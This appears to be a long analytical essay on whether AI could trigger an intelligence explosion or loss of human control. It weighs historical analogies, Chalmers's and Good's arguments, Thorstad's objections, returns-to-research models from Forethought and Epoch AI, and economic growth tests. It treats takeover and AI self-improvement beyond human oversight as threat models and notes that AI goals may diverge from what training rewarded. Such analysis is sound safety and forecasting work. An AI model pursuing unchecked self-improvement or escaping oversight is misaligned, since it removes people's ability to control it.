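A more sceptical forecaster might start with a 10% chance, as if eight failures had already occurred. The chance is then (n + 1)/(n + 10).

| Past cases, all successes | Laplace's rule | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One | 67% | 18% |
| Two | 75% | 25% |
| Three | 80% | 31% |

Laplace's rule gives the claim about loss of control a probability of 67%, based on one case. But the rule gives 50% with no cases, so three-quarters of the 67% comes from the starting assumption. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

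The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and alike, with the same chance of success each time, and that the next event is another case of the same kind. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about that last point. The rule also assumes that the count includes the failures. Elephants, crows, dolphins and octopuses all evolved unusually capable brains, and none of them took control of anything. If people are the one success among ten such lineages, Laplace's rule gives the next case a 2/12, or 17%, chance of success. Yudkowsky could answer that the other nine lacked language, so they never reached the threshold that matters. That may be true, but the argument would then rest on a theory about thresholds rather than on the count. The count is also biased, because only a species that had succeeded could make it.

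### When the old units survive inside the new ones

Biologists have a longer list of transitions in which life came to be organised in a new way. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), including the first chromosomes, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, many-celled bodies, insect colonies and human language. In many of them, units that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

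When smaller living units combined into larger ones, the smaller units often survived. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived freely. They still carry their own DNA, but in humans they keep only 37 genes and can't live outside the cell. Worker honeybees are healthy, capable animals that mostly leave reproduction to the queen. Free-living bacteria and solitary bees also remain common. So besides staying in charge or disappearing, people might live on inside a larger system that limits what they can do.

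Vinge drew on biology for a more hopeful route to the singularity, in which people and computers work together ever more closely. He cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution. He also cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life as we know it began as an addition to simpler life based on growing crystals. Cairns-Smith's theory is a less comforting precedent than Vinge made it sound, because in his theory organic life eventually stopped depending on the crystals.

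The comparison has a serious weakness. Natural selection held the new wholes together over many generations because their parts shared an interest in reproducing. A body's cells have the same genes, and worker bees are close relatives of the queen's other offspring. People and AI systems have no such shared interest. Companies, laws and markets tie them together, and these can change within years.

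### What the record suggests about future agents

The history best supports the prediction that change will get faster, but it doesn't support a particular speed. People transformed the Earth quickly by evolutionary standards but slowly by human ones, since nearly 290,000 years passed between the earliest known modern humans and the first farms. Yudkowsky points out that brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas an AI might spread to thousands of times as much hardware in minutes. That is a reason to expect a faster transition, but it comes from how computers work rather than from this history.

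Past transitions differ in how many agents shared the gains. All known life seems to descend from a single ancestor, and only one human species survives. Farming, however, began independently in several regions, and industry spread from Britain to its rivals. Hanson sees a trend towards more equal gains over the last three transitions, which he attributes to ideas becoming easier to copy. According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with him, he thinks early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, whereas the first farmers and industrialists gained only a significant one, because others could copy or trade with them.

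That trend rests on three cases, and "significant" is too weak a word for what happened to some of the losers. British colonists destroyed Aboriginal Tasmanian society within a few decades. Copying is also more limited in the case of AI, because a rival company can adopt an AI's improvements but a human brain can't. Yudkowsky compares people in an economy with such AIs to a country that cannot adopt any new technology.

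Many machines might also act as a single agent. In the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that millions of copies of one loyal, capable mind could act together in a way no human group ever has. Hanson doubted it, since twins quarrel and political movements split. No past transition involved exact copies of a mind, so we can't settle the disagreement from history.

Past gains in intelligence are an even weaker guide to what machines would want. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but humans, the first animals able to understand this, also want friendship, comfort and knowledge, and chose smaller families as they became richer. This is one clear case of a process producing agents whose goals differ from what it rewarded. It suggests that developers shouldn't assume an AI will want what its training rewarded. But it gives no hint of what the AI would want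 instead, because human desires come from a long past as social apes, which machines don't share.

Vinge thought humanity could become physically extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening outcome. He asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. Probably no more than 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, compared with more than eight billion people, and the main reasons for their low numbers are that people hunt them and clear their forests. Yet in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees, which it had funded for decades. The chimpanzees had no power to compel either outcome, and how people treat weaker animals has depended on what people wanted and believed at the time.

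Unlike chimpanzees, which played no part in designing humans, people are building AI and can influence what it is like. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable if it was possible at all, but he believed that people could choose some of its starting conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

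## The intelligence explosion: the argument from self-improvement

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion starts from what a sufficiently capable machine could do and, unlike the comparison with apes, does not rely on the past.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and thought human survival depended on building it early.

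This argument would be just as strong if the world economy had always grown at the same rate. Its weak point is the step from a machine that designs better than people do to one that can repeatedly design something better than itself. A machine might find in one year every improvement that people would have found in fifty, and then have only small ones left to find.

The philosopher David Chalmers made that step explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

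1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much less dramatic than a takeover within a week. Each premise also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building such machines.

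Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Given the AI systems of 2026, that forecast looks too cautious.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how people first build AI. A more exact emulation of a brain is no cleverer than the brain, so emulation alone might stop at the human level. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Premise 2 has become easier to accept because machine learning produced today's systems.

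Premise 3 contains the difficult step in Good's argument. Chalmers defends it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations they are more than a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. But Chalmers also considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation still designs a better one, but there is no explosion, because the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than at the start.

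Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also describes a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. In Yudkowsky's version from 1996, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers run on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula gives an infinite speed after four years.

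Both the thesis and the 10% figures assume a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that an argument that works on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) makes a similar complaint about claims that AI is "improving exponentially". Unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has steps that are known to be equal.

Chalmers's solution is to replace intelligence with any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. It is then a separate question whether science, diplomacy or anything else that people care about would improve along with programming.

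He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. AI companies have begun to discuss this choice. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid AI self-improvement without human oversight.

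### When the feedback speeds up

The proportionality thesis is a claim about the returns to research, which economists know how to measure. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume that AI systems do all AI software research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so the research workforce grows in proportion to software quality.

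Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, so the workforce must more than double to finish it sooner. Progress therefore speeds up only if r is above 1.

In this example, the first doubling of effort takes a year, and the workforce grows only at the end of each round.

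| Round | Months taken if r = 2 | Software quality afterwards | Months taken if r = 0.5 | Software quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 24 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 256 | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1,024 | 48 | 5.7 |

With r = 2, the rounds shorten so quickly that any number of them fits into two years. With r = 0.5, software keeps improving but takes more than 11 years to become 5.7 times better. With r = 1, every round takes a year and doubles the software's performance, which is exponential growth.

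### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the returns to self-improvement are too low for an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

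Thorstad first argues that very few things grow hyperbolically for long, so anyone who predicts such growth needs excellent evidence for it. This is a fair response to forecasts of superintelligence within days. Chalmers's conclusion needs less evidence because exponential growth would be enough. An intelligence that doubled every two years would be a hundred times greater in about 13 years, well within the "decades" Chalmers allows. But Thorstad regards sustained exponential growth as a very strong assumption too, so even this weaker conclusion needs evidence.

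Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. In chip-making, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

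But the chip figures imply that r was around 5, well above 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over that period, while the eighteen-fold rise in research effort amounts to about four doublings. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, as the feedback model requires, progress would have accelerated sharply even though each improvement was harder to find than the last. That didn't happen, because the researchers were people, whose numbers grew far more slowly. Returns in other fields may be much worse, and Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software.

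Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and it would be surprising if AI made all of these thousands of times faster overnight. (Economists raise the same objection about the economy as a whole.)

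Davidson and Houlden assume no new chips, which avoids hardware delays, and they allow for other bottlenecks. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Yet in a simple version of their model, software progress becomes only 15 times faster. They use a range of 2 to 32 times for this speed-up, with a median of 8. A tenfold limit is compatible with that median, and progress eight times as fast would still be a drastic change. But a firm limit would stop further improvements in AI from speeding up research any more.

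His fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limit. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that training an AI capable of replacing human researchers would take about 10^28 calculations. The rest of the range comes largely from guesses about how much better than the brain a learning system could be, an uncertainty they call "massive".

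Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

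The board games illustrate Chalmers's point about scales. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This reply doesn't work for weather forecasting, where the measure of accuracy isn't logarithmic. An intelligence explosion depends on how much a better AI adds to research, which neither Elo ratings nor forecast accuracy measures.

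### One comparison and one trend

Thorstad also examines the evidence that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered for high returns. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single comparison from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything themselves. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence.

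These objections are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers himself claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

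Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low, partly because developers could give an AI more hardware or train it on something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

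One of Bostrom's illustrations assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He justifies the assumption with a trend like Moore's law, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant, because chip research required eighteen times as much by 2014.

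That correction weakens the argument less than Thorstad suggests. The number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. With r around 5, the feedback model still gives hyperbolic growth. To rule that out, he needs his separate claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, and that claim depends on the choice of scale.

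### Forethought's estimate of the returns

Davidson and Houlden replace the example of Turing with data from AI research. Their starting point is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. They then make a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
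| Epoch AI's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI further after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to each step. For example, the increase from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes that doubling the efficiency of training is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings instead of two, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and keeping the other steps the same lowers the final estimate to almost exactly 1.

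Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress speeds up after AI takes over, which follows almost directly from how much of that range lies above 1. They also estimate about a 60% chance that one year would bring at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring at least ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could write only short stretches of convincing text, and ChatGPT.

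Most of the speed in the median case comes from the arrival of the AI researchers, with the feedback adding little. In the full model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The constant p is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and share the same computers. With their median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. In terms of the earlier growth equation, the scale effect B is 0.05, compared with 0.55 in Roodman's fit to world output. Even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to become a million times better before the pace doubled.

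The initial eightfold speed-up would be enough by itself to produce their main result. If it lasted a year, it would bring eight years of software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals about four years of overall AI progress. A forecaster could therefore reject the explosion and still expect unusually fast progress that year. The scenario assumes, however, that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe or to understand how they work.

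### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. If that is scarce, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter to allow for this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the reduction could be much larger.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill first estimate r from the number of published papers in computer vision, language modelling and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty ranges include values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. For instance, language models use a design feature borrowed from computer vision, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the work behind them.

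They therefore try another method, using figures from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96.

That estimate still assumes that computing power grows along with everything else. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would stay fixed and only the amount of thinking would rise. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r would then be only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. If Davidson and Houlden's calculation used the same reduction instead of a cut of a quarter, their final estimate would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5.

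The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds comes from the share of research money that goes to computing. That share is a reasonable guide to small changes in a company's budget, but it may be a poor guide to a world with 900 times as much thinking. Cleverer researchers might design much more informative experiments, which would favour Davidson and Houlden. But if no amount of thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, the feedback fails whatever the value of r.

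### How fast algorithms are improving

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to track over several years because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any given test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale so they could compare systems that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same ability a year later.

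Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used vast computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. Matching an inefficient model using less computing power is easier than improving on the best model.

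These figures measure the results of research but not the effort behind them, so they don't give r directly. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's formula to each one, keeping their figures for OpenAI's growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if computing power keeps growing | r if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.56 | 0.52 |
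| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 2.41 | 0.80 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 3.56 | 1.19 |

Only the highest estimate gives an r above 1 when computing power is held fixed. The calculation treats OpenAI's growth as representative of the whole field. If total research effort, including universities, grew more slowly than OpenAI, every value in the table should be higher.

Kaplan, writing from inside a leading company, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what AI models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. MIRI's method relies on outside estimates of computing power. If those estimates are too high by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than they imply.

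A larger share for algorithms also makes a software-only explosion more important, because the feedback would affect most AI progress, rather than the half that Davidson and Houlden assume. But the share doesn't measure how much research the improvements took. Anthropic's researchers found these algorithms while its computing power was growing, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

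### How good AI is at research

An explosion also requires AI that can do the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding program carried them out for every model, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's attempt at a problem with the best attempt by the human experts who tried it, from a pool of 24.

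Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' scores while using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost about a thirtieth as much. This is evidence on the question that divides Forethought from Ho and Whitfill, because it shows that better thinking can replace some experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently raises research input by about 75%.

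The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If that continued, the models' growing skill would more than make up for a halt in the growth of computing power. But the faster trend covers less than a year, and it disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn measure the same models by their final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Whether there has been an acceleration therefore depends on the choice of scale, the issue that worried Chalmers.

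TasteVal gives the models their research problems, so it doesn't test whether they can choose good ones. Other tests suggest they are weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

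Skill at single tasks also adds less to overall progress than one might expect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at AI companies 1.6 times as fast, but that this makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress also depends on experiments and larger training runs.

AI progress has sped up, as it should if the feedback were already strong, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when companies began to train models to reason step by step. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that a later jump in Anthropic's models came from AI making the company's researchers more productive. He points out that Anthropic may instead have caught up with its rivals or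 trained an unusually large model.

### How much now rests on past cases

Good's argument needed no data, but the current argument for an explosion depends on r, which researchers estimate from past research. People did nearly all of that research, and their numbers rose gradually while computing power grew. Using these estimates to predict what AI researchers would do on a fixed stock of chips assumes that adding them would be like adding human researchers, and that the returns would stay similar as the workforce grew far beyond any past size. The argument is therefore inductive in the same sense as the extrapolations from economic history.

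Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, but even the best researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can learn from it.

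The argument does have advantages over one from population or world output. Its data are recent, its mechanism is explicit, and researchers can test its most important unknown. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small runs were a reliable guide, a shortage of computing power would matter much less. But a full test would need a training run as large as those of the leading AI companies, and very few organisations can afford one.

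## Growth models that add AI, and economists' tests of them

Economic growth depends on how much of the economy's work machines can take over, and farms, factories and hospitals need many kinds of work besides programming. Machines that quickly improved their own software would therefore not necessarily make the whole economy grow explosively. In a 2021 report, Davidson used economists' growth models to examine whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth is plausible with sufficiently advanced AI but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

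### Inputs that grow with output

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital, such as machines and buildings, is always accumulable because people reinvest part of what they produce. Ideas are also accumulable if part of what people produce pays for research. Labour was accumulable until around 1880, when the demographic transition stopped higher output from leading to a larger population.

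Growth accelerates when all three inputs can be accumulated, because doubling them all more than doubles output. Roodman gives the example of an economy that reinvests what it produces.

Davidson's simplest version has a single accumulable stock, K:

output = K^α

increase in K per year = s × output

The growth rate of K is therefore s·K^(α − 1). As K gets bigger, growth slows if α is below 1 and speeds up if α is above 1. With several inputs, α is the sum of the exponents on the inputs that can be accumulated.

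For illustration, let capital have an exponent of 0.4, labour 0.6 and accumulated research 0.25. (The last figure matches Roodman's estimate of how quickly research gets harder.)

| Period | Accumulable inputs | α | Effect on their growth rate when they double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | Capital, labour, research | 1.25 | Rises by 19% |
| Since 1880 | Capital, research | 0.65 | Falls by 22% |
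| If AI replaces workers | Capital, AI labour, research | 1.25 | Rises by 19% |

In the middle row, growth fades unless something outside the loop adds workers. In the twentieth century, the population kept growing for reasons other than rising output, and the number of researchers grew exponentially. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this explains the recent steady growth.

Someone can therefore accept that growth has been steady since 1900 and still expect it to explode later. The same theory implies that growth will slow this century if population growth slows and AI does not replace workers.

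Even with the loop restored, growth could accelerate slowly. With α = 1.25 and initial output growth of 3% a year, growth would take 150 years to reach 30% a year. Explosive growth this century would also require either AI workers cheap enough to make growth jump when they arrive, or research difficulty that rises more slowly than Roodman estimated.

### One task that only people can do

The last row of the table assumes that AI can replace all human labour. Suppose instead that production involves ten equally important tasks and machines can do only nine of them:

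output = 10 / (9/M + 1/H)

M is the amount of machine work on each of the nine tasks, and H is the amount of human work on the tenth. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If M rises tenfold, output reaches 5.3. If M rises a thousandfold, output reaches 9.9, and more machine work alone cannot raise it past 10. If everyone who used to do the other nine tasks moves to the tenth, H rises to 10 and the ceiling rises to 100. After that, output can grow only as fast as human work on the last task.

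The ceiling exists because machine work is a poor substitute for the missing human work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily producers replace one input with another that has become cheaper. It is 0.5 in this example, and there would be no ceiling if it were 1 or above.

Even with a ceiling of this kind, growth could be explosive for a time. If output rose a hundredfold in 15 years, for example, growth would average 36% a year, which is above Davidson's threshold.

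### Does an extraordinary forecast need extraordinary evidence?

Someone who distrusts all such models can still rely on Davidson's ignorance story, in which 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise in the growth rate. This argument is reasonable but weak, since a rate that has changed before could also fall.

Most economists don't expect such rapid growth. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson gives some reasons to discount this. The experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average, and the organisers showed them growth data only from 1900 onwards and didn't ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

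A common objection is that such a wild forecast needs very strong evidence. Karnofsky takes this to mean that some simple way of estimating the odds makes the forecast look very unlikely. For example, founders who expect to build the next Google must explain why they differ from the vast number of founders who failed to build one. But for AI, several simple ways of estimating the odds give different answers.

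One approach is to count centuries. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15–30%. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky raises this to about one in 1,000, because a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation, if one ever begins, will probably begin within the next 100,000 years. Other evidence would still have to raise the chance from one in 1,000 to at least 15%.

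Another approach is to count the years people have spent trying to build AI. Serious attempts began only in 1956, so several decades of failure are weak evidence that the task takes centuries. An Open Philanthropy report that used almost no other information put the chance of artificial general intelligence at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Karnofsky also points to the world economy's longer history of acceleration in answer to the complaint that it never changes so fast. But he accepts that steady recent growth is a good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

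This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the forecast without looking at the details. It is weaker support for a high probability, because the two counts differ by a factor of about 200 and neither is obviously right. AI has also advanced so far since 2021 that direct evidence about it should now matter much more than either count.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of a singularity in economic data. He argues that fast progress in computing doesn't necessarily affect overall growth, because people need food as well as electronic output, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect depends on how well information can replace those other inputs.

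In his model, labour is fixed, and the technology in "information capital" (computers, software and the like) improves by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, this progress eventually stops mattering, as in the ten-task example. If it is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and growth approaches

growth rate = h + s × (output / capital)

Here h is the 10% rate of improvement and s is the share of output that people save. Output per unit of capital rises by 10% a year, so growth keeps speeding up. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also keeps speeding up, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

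Output in this model is finite at every date, as on Kurzweil's double exponential curve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replaces the fixed 10% improvement with data that the economy generates as it grows. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even though extra data can bring steeply diminishing returns.

Nordhaus then checked six predictions against US data:

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
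|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | About 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, although the share of computer equipment fell recently | Positive |
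| Official figures miss productivity gains from computing | No broad surge in industries that use computing | Negative |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly, which would raise growth, but only up to a limit. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from such goods, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

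Nordhaus estimated how long the trends in the two positive tests would take to produce growth above 20% a year. In his model, growth exceeds this rate when capital's share of income reaches 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the recent trend continued. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to produce such growth. He concluded that the singularity was not near. In a 2015 draft, he used a partly different list of signs and reached the same conclusion.

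The dates are less convincing than the tests because they come from a straight-line extrapolation, whereas the model predicts acceleration. If the model is right, capital's share should start to rise faster as growth picks up and reach 80% sooner than the extrapolation implies.

### The tests with data to 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of the six tests every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped two others because timely data are hard to get. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could raise or lower it. Nordhaus's own equation supports that decision, since output per unit of capital eventually rises in his model.

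The lab added other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Overall, it saw "no decisive evidence".

Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were neutral. The two strong signals were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which had been rising for years before modern AI. The lab's method fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds the trend flat from 2010, and calls a result strong if it lies above 95% of the values that chance would produce around that flat line. A measure can therefore get the top rating just by continuing its earlier rise.

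Several of the mild signals also concern inputs to production, such as computing equipment and electricity. The interest-rate signal was rated neutral in an earlier edition by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and has since moved to mild. Interest rates should rise before an explosion, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, but they also rise for many ordinary reasons.

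### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Both sides of the argument so far treat steady growth as growth by a constant percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity (TFP) instead grows by roughly the same amount each year. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% once productivity had doubled, 40 years later. An additive rule, in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, correctly forecast the 2019 level when fitted to data from 1947 to 1983. An exponential rule, in which productivity rises by a fixed percentage, overshot when fitted to the same data.

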